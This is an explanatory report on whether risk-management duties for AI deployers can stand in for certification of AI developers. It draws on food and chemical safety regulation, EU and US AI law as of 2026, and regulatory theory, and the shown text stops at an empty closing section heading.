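# Can risk management by AI deployers replace certification of AI developers?

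## Two ways to regulate a risky technology: certify the maker or make the user plan

Governments have two broad ways to protect people from a risky technology that private firms make and sell. Under certification, a body independent of the firm examines the product or the firm itself, and nobody may use the product until that body approves. Most countries certify new medicines and passenger aircraft this way. Under management-based regulation, the law requires a firm to analyse the risks of its own operations, write a plan to reduce them and, usually, follow the plan. Many food processors and chemical plants work under such rules.

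In AI, the two approaches tend to apply to different companies. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. It buys access to a language model, writes instructions for it, connects it to the appointments system and puts it on the hospital website. The company that trained the model is the developer, and the hospital, which puts the AI system to use, is the deployer. A developer that uses its own model or sells access to it is also a deployer. Developers often use a new model inside the company before they release it, a practice called internal deployment. Few companies train frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, but a very large number of organisations deploy it.

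Under certification, an outside body would test the model, or examine how the developer builds its models, before the hospital could buy access. Management-based regulation could instead start with the hospital. Its staff would have to identify what might go wrong (a wrong dose, a leaked record, a bad answer to a suicidal patient), choose safeguards, such as having a pharmacist read every answer about dosage, and keep checking that the safeguards work.

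### Where a rule can act

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), the paper that gave the approach its name, classifies rules by the stage of an organisation's work they target: planning, acting or output. Suppose regulators want to stop a factory that cooks chicken from shipping meat with live bacteria in it. A technology-based rule would target the acting stage by telling the factory which oven to install. A performance standard would target output by capping the share of contaminated samples, leaving the method to the factory. A management-based rule would target planning by requiring the factory to work out where bacteria could survive in its own process and write down what it will do about them.

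A rule that requires a particular oven gives the factory no reason to look for a better one, and a cap on contamination works only as well as the government can measure contamination. Planning rules appeal to governments mainly where firms differ too much for one technology to suit them all and results are too hard to measure. But these rules rely heavily on the firm to take the public's interest seriously while it plans.

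Plans under such rules usually have to cover the hazards, the steps to reduce them, monitoring, correction of problems, staff training and some way of judging whether the whole arrangement works. Beyond that, the regimes vary a good deal. A law may impose a planning mandate, which is a duty to write the plan, an implementation mandate, which is a duty to carry it out, or both. Some regulators approve plans in advance and others never do. Some rely on outside checks, meaning inspection, testing or auditing by someone the firm does not control. Some of those checkers are third-party auditors, private bodies that the firm often chooses and pays.

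Certification can happen at any of the three stages, since a certifier could examine a design, test a finished product or read a management plan. Its defining feature is that an outsider decides before use. The planning laws use the word more loosely. American chemical plants "certify" their own operating procedures every year, which means only that the employer vouches for them.

### HACCP: the food processor's plan

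US law requires Department of Agriculture (USDA) inspectors to be in meat plants continuously, where they look at and smell carcasses, a method nicknamed "poke and sniff". Microbes are hard to find that way, so in 1996 the USDA also ordered meat and poultry plants to plan for hazards, using a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). Regulators around the world have since adopted it.

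*Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996), in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires a meat plant to begin by drawing a flow chart of every step its product goes through and identifying who will eat the product. The plant must then list the hazards that are reasonably likely to occur, meaning those a prudent plant would control for because they have happened before or reasonably could. The list must also cover hazards that arise before the meat reaches the plant, such as drug residues and animal diseases from the farm.

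Next the plant identifies its critical control points, the steps, such as cooking, at which it can prevent a hazard, eliminate it or reduce it to an acceptable level. For each point the plant sets a critical limit, such as a minimum temperature, and decides how and how often staff will measure it. When a reading falls outside the limit, staff must find and remove the cause, bring the step back under control, act to prevent a repeat and keep any unsafe product off the market. If something happens that the plan does not cover, they hold the product back, and a trained person decides whether the plan has to change.

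Employees record actual values when they take them, with the date, the time and their signature or initials. Someone reviews these records before the product ships, and where practicable it should be someone who did not make them. The plant must also test at the outset that the plan works, and reassess it at least once a year and whenever something relevant changes, such as the source of its raw materials.

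A responsible official signs the plan, which commits the plant to carrying it out, so HACCP mandates both planning and implementation. Coglianese and Lazer note that the USDA does not approve the plan beforehand. But this planning rule retains a good deal of older regulation. The USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service can read the plan and the records, take its own measurements at a control point and collect samples, and the government may treat food from a plant without a proper plan as adulterated, meaning unfit for sale. Plants must also set their critical limits to meet any performance standards the service has issued.

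### PSM and RMP: the chemical plant's plan

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. US chemical plants had over a dozen accidents in the 1980s that could have ended as badly. Congress saw poor internal management as a main cause and added planning requirements to the Clean Air Act in its 1990 amendments, which led to two sets of rules. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) runs the Process Safety Management (PSM) standard, which dates from 1992 and protects workers. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs the Risk Management Program (RMP), which protects the public outside the plant. The two overlap so much that the agencies let a firm satisfy both with a single management system.

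PSM covers any process involving a listed chemical at or above a set quantity, for example 1,500 pounds of chlorine or 250 pounds of methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped at Bhopal. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires the employer to collect written information before any analysis. This information covers how toxic and reactive the chemicals are, what happens if someone mixes the wrong ones, the safe upper and lower limits for temperature and pressure, and what the equipment is made of.

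The process hazard analysis, the core of the standard, comes only after that. A team works through what could go wrong using one of several recognised methods. The simplest is a checklist, while a fault tree traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. At least one member must have experience of that process. The team must consider past incidents, human error and what happens if safeguards fail. The employer must then resolve the team's recommendations, write a schedule for the work and repeat the analysis at least every five years.

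After the analysis, the plant writes operating procedures for start-up, normal running, emergency shutdown and the other phases of work. It trains workers on them, with a refresher at least every three years. Before changing a chemical, technology or procedure, it must assess how the change would affect safety. It must begin investigating within 48 hours of any incident that caused or could have caused a catastrophic release. It keeps an emergency plan for the whole site. Every three years it audits its own compliance, with at least one auditor who knows the process. The audit paragraph does not require an outside auditor.

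RMP also covers a facility's neighbours. According to EPA's *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule Overview*, a facility needs a hazard assessment, a prevention programme and an emergency response programme. The assessment includes a five-year accident history and an estimate of how far the harm from a worst-case release would reach. Facilities file a summary, called the risk management plan, and refile it every five years. EPA makes the plans available to the public, and local fire and police services use them to prepare for accidents. At the end of 2019, EPA held plans from about 12,000 facilities (EPA 2020).

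The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994) impose heavier duties on more dangerous processes. The duties are lightest for a process whose worst-case accident would not reach the public and which has caused no death, injury or environmental clean-up off the site in five years. The firm must document those facts and coordinate with local responders. Processes that fall under PSM, and those in certain industries such as oil refining, carry the heaviest duties, and all others fall in between. EPA and state agencies may inspect without warning to check whether a plan exists and whether the firm follows it.

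How much outside checking RMP should require is disputed. Amendments from 2024 would make some facilities use auditors who meet tests of competence and independence, with a compliance date of May 10, 2027. In February 2026, EPA proposed in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) to rescind or modify several of these amendments, including the audit provisions, partly to remove burdens where it had no specific data showing fewer accidental releases. EPA had called the programme effective at preventing accidents in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2017). In August 2026, the law firm Spencer Fane wrote in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) that it expected a final rule before the end of the year.

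### Massachusetts: a plan with no duty to carry it out

The third regime is the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989, which industry negotiated to avoid a much stricter law. In the early 1980s, residents of Woburn, Massachusetts, blamed toxic contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases. By the end of the decade, according to Coglianese and Nash (2006) in *Management-Based Strategies*, a public-interest group looked likely to win a law that would ban or phase out a broad range of toxic chemicals. The legislature passed the negotiated Act unanimously.

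The act covers firms in manufacturing and some other sectors that have ten or more full-time workers and use large amounts of listed chemicals. For most chemicals, the threshold is 25,000 pounds a year if the firm makes or processes the substance and 10,000 pounds if it uses it in some other way. Section 11 of the act, the Massachusetts General Court's *Toxics use reduction plans*, requires the firm to write a plan that covers each production unit. For each unit, the firm measures how much of each chemical goes in and how much comes out as waste or emissions, and evaluates technologies and procedures that could reduce the amount. It then names the ones it intends to adopt, with a schedule and the expected costs and savings. Six months before the plan is due, the firm must tell all its employees and ask them for ideas.

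A toxics use reduction planner, licensed by the state based on exams or experience, then certifies that the plan meets the state's criteria. This certification covers only the plan, not the factory or its chemicals. Under *Toxics Use Reduction*, a regulation of the Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection (MassDEP), a "limited practice" planner certifies plans for his or her own employer.

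The full plan stays on the premises, where officials can ask to see it, and the state publishes only a summary. Every year, firms also report their chemical use and the figures they compile themselves for the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), the federal public record of toxic releases. They update their plans every two years, but after the initial plan and two updates they may switch to certain alternatives.

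The act does not require firms to follow their plans or meet individual reduction targets. MassDEP describes the plan as identifying the methods, "if any", that the company intends to use. A firm could study its chemicals carefully, decide to change nothing, and still comply fully. By 2006, fourteen states had similar laws.

### The deployer's position

In all of these regimes, the firm that writes the plan also runs the dangerous process, so its staff can read the thermometer, close the valve or change the recipe. PSM also requires the employer to disclose its trade secrets to whoever carries out the hazard analysis, though the employer may ask them to sign confidentiality agreements.

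An AI deployer is often in a much weaker position. The hospital did not build its model and usually cannot look inside it. It sees the model's answers and whatever documents the developer chooses to provide, but not the training data. Where the developer keeps the model on its own servers, the hospital has no copy, and the developer may replace the model with a new version on its own timetable. A trade-secrets clause like the one in PSM would do little to help the hospital's analysts, because the secrets they need belong to another company.

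The meat plant's situation is closest to the hospital's, since it also buys material whose history it knows only in part, and under HACCP it is still responsible for hazards from the farm. But the plant can cook the chicken, which kills the bacteria whatever happened on the farm. The hospital can control some hazards in a similar way. If a pharmacist approves every dosage answer, a wrong one can be stopped before it reaches a patient, however the model came to produce it. For other hazards, the hospital has no control point. Thieves may steal the model from the developer, another customer may use it to plan a crime, or it may do damage during internal deployment, before any hospital knows about it.

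A developer that deploys its own model can inspect what it runs, as a refinery can, so its plan could address hazards that a hospital's plan cannot. But if nobody outside the company checks that plan, the developer is judging its own product, which certification is meant to prevent.

In older regimes, a planning duty has sometimes supplemented stricter control and sometimes replaced it. HACCP was added to inspection, and the inspectors stayed in the meat plants. The Massachusetts act took the place of bans that had looked likely to pass. Deployers' plans for AI could end up in either role, and certification of developers may be weak, late or missing when they do. If plans replace certification, they have to keep people about as safe as certification would. As a supplement, they need only remove some of the risk that remains after an outsider has approved the model.

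## What AI law asks of developers and deployers in 2026

As of December 2026, no statute in the European Union or the United States requires a developer to get outside approval before releasing a frontier model. The EU's approval scheme for certain uses of AI does not start until December 2027, and it leaves most of the checking to the companies. American states have told developers to publish their own safety plans. The US federal government has no licensing law, but in June 2026 it intervened in the releases of two leading developers.

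### Europe: mostly self-assessment, and not yet

The EU's 2024 AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because they serve a purpose listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applicants, scoring credit or marking exams. Others are AI components of products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and lifts. Most duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The provider is often not the company that trained the model. For example, a small firm that builds a recruitment tool on another company's language model is the tool's provider.

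Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Under Article 43, the provider does the whole assessment itself in seven of the eight areas listed in Annex III. In the eighth, biometrics, which includes face recognition, the assessment may need a notified body, an organisation that a national government has authorised to assess products. But a provider of a biometric system can still do the assessment itself if it has fully applied the EU's official technical standards.

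AI inside regulated products follows the procedure in the relevant product law, which more often involves notified bodies. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, clarifies that a high-risk AI component does not automatically trigger an outside assessment. Manufacturers may still rely on official standards instead where product law allows it.

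A provider can also conclude that its Annex III system poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt from the high-risk rules. It must write down its reasons, which national authorities may ask to see, and enter the system in an EU database. The European Commission tried and failed to narrow this registration requirement, according to the law firm Freshfields (2026).

For most high-risk systems, then, no outsider certifies them before use. The process is closer to the way an American chemical plant certifies its own operating procedures. National authorities can order a dangerous system withdrawn, but only after it has reached the market.

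### What European deployers will owe

Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it performs. If they have reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, they must stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months. For Annex III systems, they must also tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them.

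If EU law treated the hospital's medicines chatbot as a medical device that needs outside assessment, the chatbot would be high-risk and the hospital would owe these duties. They suit the hazards the hospital can control, such as wrong answers about doses, but they would not require it to find out how the developer trained the model, or give it any means of doing so. Its monitoring would start from the provider's instructions.

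Article 27 goes further and requires some deployers to plan. It applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. Before first use, they must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, setting out who is affected, what harm could follow, who will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if things go wrong. They send the results to a national authority, which does not have to approve them, just as the USDA does not approve a meat plant's HACCP plan. The duty covers only Annex III uses, so it would not apply to a chatbot that was high-risk only because it was a medical device. The Omnibus also gives deployers more leeway over these assessments, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

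### The delay covers deployers too

Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would have applied from August 2, 2026 for Annex III systems and from August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Omnibus, which came into force on July 27, 2026, moved the Annex III date to December 2, 2027 and the date for regulated products to August 2, 2028. The Parliament and Council said they delayed the dates because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the bodies that assess products and supervise compliance.

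The postponement applies to deployers as well as providers. The new timetable covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Section 3 includes Articles 26 and 27, which set out duties for deployers. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) also lists the deployer's duty to inform people about AI decisions as subject to a grace period.

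So Europe did not use deployers' duties as a stopgap while providers' assessments were late. One reason to delay both is that a hospital cannot follow instructions that no provider has written. But late standards are a weaker reason to delay logging, human oversight or Article 27 assessments, most of which a deployer could do without those standards.

The Omnibus also softened Article 4, which already applied to all providers and deployers, whatever the risk of their AI systems. Article 4 used to require them to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now requires them to take measures to support that understanding. The Parliament and Council gave the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change.

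Some duties already apply. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), another law firm's note, reports that transparency rules, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, have applied since August 2, 2026. A ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent followed on December 2. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images without reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose, so a company that uses a poorly safeguarded image generator for other purposes commits no offence. For this hazard, EU lawmakers put the duty to build safeguards on the provider, which is best able to build them.

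Frontier models come under a separate chapter of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They make their own plans for doing this, which the Commission may check. The Commission can examine a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers. It does not approve models in advance, but after release it can demand that a developer restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

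Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, together with deployers in the same corporate group. National authorities supervise other deployers, including the hospital.

### The United States: a voluntary test with a threat behind it

The US federal government's main instrument is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2. It told agencies to design a voluntary testing arrangement with AI developers. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not require anyone to write a risk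 plan, and its testing section does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release.

The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the review could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

The government then showed that it could act without the order. On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use until July 1. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch.

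*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Conner, 2026), published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. Conner's reasoning is that once the government has forced one company's models off the market, other companies will treat its requests as orders. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached much the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). In October, Conner added in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that the finished framework was still secret, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

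The argument describes June and July well. OpenAI had a model ready, the government asked it to wait, and the wide launch came after the government agreed, so an outsider made the decision before general use. But this is a poor substitute for certification. The tests in the order concern hacking, so a model could pass them and still give patients dangerous advice. Because the criteria are unpublished, a hospital learns almost nothing from a model being on sale. No statute specifies when the government must intervene, and a future administration could stop intervening.

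### The states: developers' frameworks and Colorado's deployers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. This is management-based regulation, with both a planning mandate and an implementation mandate. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Under both laws, the attorney general can sue over violations, but no official approves a model before release.

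Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that lobbies for stronger AI rules. ARI's main complaint is that none of the three laws requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. A developer with a weak framework complies as long as it follows that framework. A developer can also rewrite its framework, and ARI alleges that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

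Colorado took a different route in 2024, with a law aimed largely at deployers. It covered AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, in areas like jobs, loans, housing and health care. Deployers were to run a risk-management programme against discrimination, assess each system's impact at least once a year, tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible. The law also told developers to give deployers the documentation they needed for these assessments, which would have eased the hospital's information problem. It did not provide for outside approval, but the attorney general could demand to see the paperwork.

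Colorado's legislature postponed the start of its AI law from February to June 2026. Before the new date, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law and the Justice Department intervened in the case, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported.

### Proposals for outside checks

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its duties grow with the size of the developer:

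- Any frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and notify the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also publish a risk framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it does.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also hire an independent verification organisation, or IVO, which the Commerce Department would license.

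The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, while the IVO would judge whether the framework is good enough, a test that ARI finds missing from state law. The IVO would see unredacted records, cover internal deployment as well as public release, and report to the department at least every six months.

Under the bill, a model's risks are acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh them, so a very useful model could pass despite considerable risk.

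IVOs could not block a release. If one found a fault, it would recommend a fix, and the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do in response. The bill would fine developers up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to hire an IVO, give it access, respond to it or publish its reports. It sets no fine for refusing to make a recommended fix, though the department could make some fixes compulsory by rule.

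An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Courts could review the final order. The government could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through this process, so an administration could not use export controls for that purpose.

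The bill would also let the department raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, although developers can build equally capable models with less computing power as algorithms improve. It would stop states from adding their own transparency, auditing or incident-reporting duties for developers, while leaving them free to regulate deployers. A law like Colorado's could therefore survive without its requirements for developers.

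ARI's August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would give private verifiers a smaller role. The government would set minimum safety standards and examine every covered developer itself from the start. Private verifiers could eventually share the technical work of checking whether developers follow their frameworks, but the government would always judge for itself whether those frameworks are adequate, which the blueprint treats as a matter of public policy.

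The group's practical reason is that no healthy market of verifiers exists yet, and one may never develop. The group also worries about verifiers' incentives. The blueprint would route developers' fees through a fund run by the regulator, cap how much of a verifier's income could come from one client, and rotate verifiers. In its final phase, a developer would choose one verifier for each type of risk and the government would assign another.

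The FRONTIER Act and ARI differ most sharply on liability. Under the Act, nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed unless the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. ARI would accept some protection to help a market form while government examiners are doing the same work, but wants it to shrink once safety depends mainly on the private verifiers. The bill would have the department revoke an IVO's licence if models it had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This penalty would come after the harm.

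Developers have proposals too. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that under the bill, evaluators would need no licence and the government could block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act before going to court. ARI falls between the two, with an emergency order that would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it.

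A month after the leak, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). His plan would make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. It would also require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Of these proposals, the wait is aimed most directly at internal deployment, which a hospital's risk management plan cannot affect.

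OpenAI and Google have also published blueprints for federal legislation. ARI judged in the summer that none of the proposals at the time, including these blueprints, would require developers to have adequate safety practices.

### Where certification is missing

The EU has delayed the conformity assessments it had already enacted, by 16 months for Annex III systems and by a year for AI in regulated products. Providers of most Annex III systems would have assessed themselves anyway. Neither the EU nor the United States has ever had legal certification for frontier models. The closest equivalent is the US government's informal hold on releases since June, which has no statutory basis or published criteria.

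On paper, deployers' duties fill part of the gap in Europe and Colorado. Articles 26 and 27 of the AI Act will apply from December 2027, and only to high-risk uses. Colorado wrote a fuller risk-management duty than Article 26 but postponed it, and by mid-2026 it was being challenged in court. Neither set of duties covers hazards outside the deployer's own operations, such as the theft of a model. Until the European duties apply, a hospital there that offers patients a chatbot must tell them they are talking to a machine and help its staff understand the system, but the AI Act does not yet require it to plan for wrong answers.

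## What theory predicts about mandated planning

A hospital knows its own patients, staff and routines far better than an AI regulator could. Coglianese and Lazer base their case for management-based regulation on gaps like this. They assume that a firm can usually find ways to make its operations safer at lower cost than the government can, but has too little reason to pay for the work or share what it learns. If research, monitoring and enforcement were free, a government could write a perfect rule of any type. Because they cost money, it should pick the rule that achieves a given level of safety at the lowest total cost to firms and regulators.

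### Where planning rules have an advantage

That choice depends mainly on how cheaply the government can measure the harm and how similar the firms are. Where measurement is cheap, a performance standard works well because each firm can find its own cheapest way to meet it. The measurement can be indirect, as when a regulator calculates a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns. Where firms run similar operations and their technology is stable, the government can identify a good technology and require it everywhere. That leaves planning rules for cases where firms differ or keep changing, and nobody can easily measure the harm.

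Performance standards can fail when the government cannot measure performance. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) describes how New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with standards for how buildings should perform. Builders tried cheaper new materials, and neither they nor the regulators had enough experience to know whether these would keep water out. The materials let water in, and the damage put several thousand homes and apartment buildings at risk of collapse.

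Food processing has both difficulties. Bacteria are spread unevenly within a batch, and some perishable food has to ship before laboratory results arrive. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote that no two juice processors use the same source of ingredients, the same technique or identical facilities. Chemical plants vary even more, and their worst accidents are too rare for a regulator to judge a plant by counting them.

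Lori Bennear, who studies environmental policy, modelled when planning rules achieve a given reduction in risk at a lower total cost to firms and government than the alternatives. Stavins and Miller (2004), in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, summarise her result as four conditions. The first two, which also appear in Coglianese and Lazer's account, are that firms differ widely and that the risk is hard to measure. Bennear adds that conventional rules would require the regulator to gather a lot of information, and that the size of the risk is uncertain. Uncertainty plausibly favours planning because having to study its hazards makes a firm produce information about them, which merely having to install a filter would not.

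All four conditions describe problems that weaken other rules, so a planning rule can still fail in an industry that meets every one of them. Coglianese and Lazer warn that the circumstances that make other standards hard to set may also make it hard for a government to recognise good management. According to *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement*, the main drawback of mandated planning is that the regulator can hardly tell whether firms are planning responsibly.

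### A firm's two decisions

To work out what a planning law should require, Coglianese and Lazer model a firm that makes two decisions. It first decides whether to plan, which means studying its operations for hazards and possible fixes, and later decides whether to carry out the plan.

Planning costs the firm Cp. Carrying out the plan brings a payoff M, the benefits to the firm minus its costs, which can be negative. The firm learns M only by planning, so before then it has to rely on the expected payoff E(M), the probability-weighted average of the possible payoffs. The government can add a penalty P1 for failing to plan and a penalty P2 for planning but not carrying out the plan. Both penalties are also expected values, so a $1 million fine with a 5% chance of detection counts as $50,000.

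A firm will carry out its plan if the net cost of doing so is less than the penalty for not doing it (M > −P2). It will make a plan if the cost of planning plus the expected net cost of carrying out the plan is less than the penalty for not planning (E(M) − Cp > −P1).

Suppose there are no penalties, and managers see a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million and a 90% chance that it will reveal nothing worth doing. The expected saving, E(M), is then $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. If planning reveals the saving, the firm will act on it without any law. Coglianese and Lazer call this Scenario A and set out three others, in which the government has to intervene.

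| Scenario | Is planning worth its cost to the firm? | Does carrying out the plan pay the firm? | Mandate needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes: E(M) − Cp > 0 | Yes: M > 0 | None | The EU's voluntary environmental management scheme |
| B | No: E(M) − Cp < 0 | Yes: M > 0 | Planning | The Massachusetts toxics law |
| C | Yes: E(M) − Cp > 0 | No: M < 0 | Implementation | A firm that looks for savings and finds a costly way to cut pollution |
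| D | No: E(M) − Cp < 0 | No: M < 0 | Both | HACCP |

If planning in the example cost $150,000, the firm would be in Scenario B. It would not spend that much for an expected saving of $100,000, but if a law made it plan and it found the $1 million saving, it would take it. The Massachusetts act relies on this idea, so it requires firms to plan but lets them ignore the plan. In one survey, about 80% of plants said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified, though one small project was enough to count.

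Coglianese and Lazer think Scenario D is probably the most common. Food processors have some interest in safe food, but investigators can seldom trace an illness back to a particular plant, so the plant bears little of the cost of a mistake. It has too little reason to look for hazards or to fix them.

Lawmakers have to choose the mandate before anyone knows M. Planning rules are supposed to be most useful in industries where firms differ widely, but the firms in such an industry will probably fall into different scenarios. A law that requires only a plan would change what Scenario B firms do, while Scenario D firms would write plans and not follow them.

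### Why a firm may prefer not to look

In Scenario C, the firm already plans but does not follow through. Coglianese and Lazer show that government efforts to make it follow through can backfire.

Suppose the firm with a 10% chance of finding a $1 million saving also has a 10% chance of finding a measure that benefits only the public, which the regulator would then force it to adopt at a cost of $2 million. The expected payoff from planning is now $100,000 minus $200,000, or a loss of $100,000. Even if planning were free, the firm would do better not to look. The public would then lose both the $2 million measure and the improvement the firm would have made for its own benefit.

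In theory, a planning mandate can change that calculation. If planning costs $50,000, the firm expects to lose $150,000 by planning, so it will plan once the penalty for not planning, P1, exceeds $150,000. But if inspectors cannot tell a serious search from a superficial one, the firm can search superficially, write a plan, and avoid the penalty for little more than the cost of the paperwork.

The firm could also search properly, find the $2 million problem and leave it out of the plan. Management-based regulation is meant to use knowledge that the firm's experts have and inspectors lack. Coglianese and Lazer point out that the hazards only those experts would notice are also the easiest to hide.

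How much the regulator has to know depends on the scenario. In Scenario B it may be enough to check effort, for example whether the firm hired trained people and studied the causes of its hazards, because the firm will act on good findings in its own interest. In Scenarios C and D the regulator needs to see the underlying data, have the technical skill to judge whether the plan follows from them, and be able to check that the firm carries it out. Penalties for falsifying data, whistleblower protection and some independent measurement would help. Firms will tend to write plans that minimise their costs if the regulator cannot judge the planning, and will carry out their plans only when doing so is cheap if it cannot check the follow-through.

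The wording of the rule also matters. Massachusetts asks firms to show a "good faith and reasonable effort" to identify ways to use fewer toxic chemicals. An inspector will struggle to apply that phrase consistently, and one who has grown too close to a firm can read it in the firm's favour. The EPA's rules for chemical plants are stricter and list what operating procedures must cover. An inspector can check such a list, but every added requirement removes some of the flexibility that planning rules are meant to give firms. Regulators sometimes compromise by keeping the binding rule general and publishing detailed guidance that firms may depart from.

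The model assumes that firms are calculating, but Coglianese and Lazer mention that real firms may not have thought about a problem until a law made them. In that case, a planning mandate could do more good than the model predicts, because some managers would act on what they found even at a modest cost.

### Leashes for AI

Two decades later, *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) applied the same reasoning to AI. It uses "guardrail" for a fixed rule that dictates a design or a measurable result. To write one, a regulator has to know in advance which designs or results are right. For example, a model barred from using race as an input could still learn to discriminate from zip codes.

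The main argument for mandated planning is that AI varies too much for any single design rule or performance test. Companies use it to steer cars, choose social media posts and sort job applicants. Models differ in structure and training data, and small changes in training can greatly change how they perform. The harms differ too. In 2018, a self-driving test car in Arizona struck and killed a woman whom its software had detected but failed to classify correctly. A London coroner found that social media contributed to the death of a 14-year-old girl. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool because it favoured men.

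General-purpose models add to the difficulty because one model can do many different jobs. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) concludes that even performance standards and liability after the event, which usually leave firms more freedom, suit such models poorly because regulators would struggle to monitor and enforce them.

Coglianese and Crum compare management-based regulation of firms that develop or deploy AI to a leash, which gives a dog room to explore while a person holds the other end. A firm would document what its system is for and how it could fail. It might also have staff attack the system to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and set up channels for reporting harm after release. Regulators could ask to see the records and the training data. The requirements would be stricter for a delivery robot than for a film recommender, because more could go wrong. Coglianese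 and Crum cite studies of pollution and food safety to show that planning rules can reduce risk.

Their proposal allows a good deal of outside control. They suggest that an auditor or regulator who reviewed the Arizona company's plan might have called for more testing at night. If a model's training data or design has a known history of leaking sensitive information, they would consider requiring a regulator to approve the firm's management plan. They also accept fixed rules where both the hazard and the remedy are clear. A law could require a chatbot to give a crisis hotline number to anyone who asks how to harm themselves, and AI-assisted brakes could have to pass the same test as other brakes.

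This mixture is normal in older industries. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (National Academies, 2018) notes that where a single failure can be catastrophic, regulators tend to combine management requirements with narrower rules aimed at particular sources of risk. It advises regulators to match the type of rule to the problem, the industry and their own capacity.

### Objections to the leash

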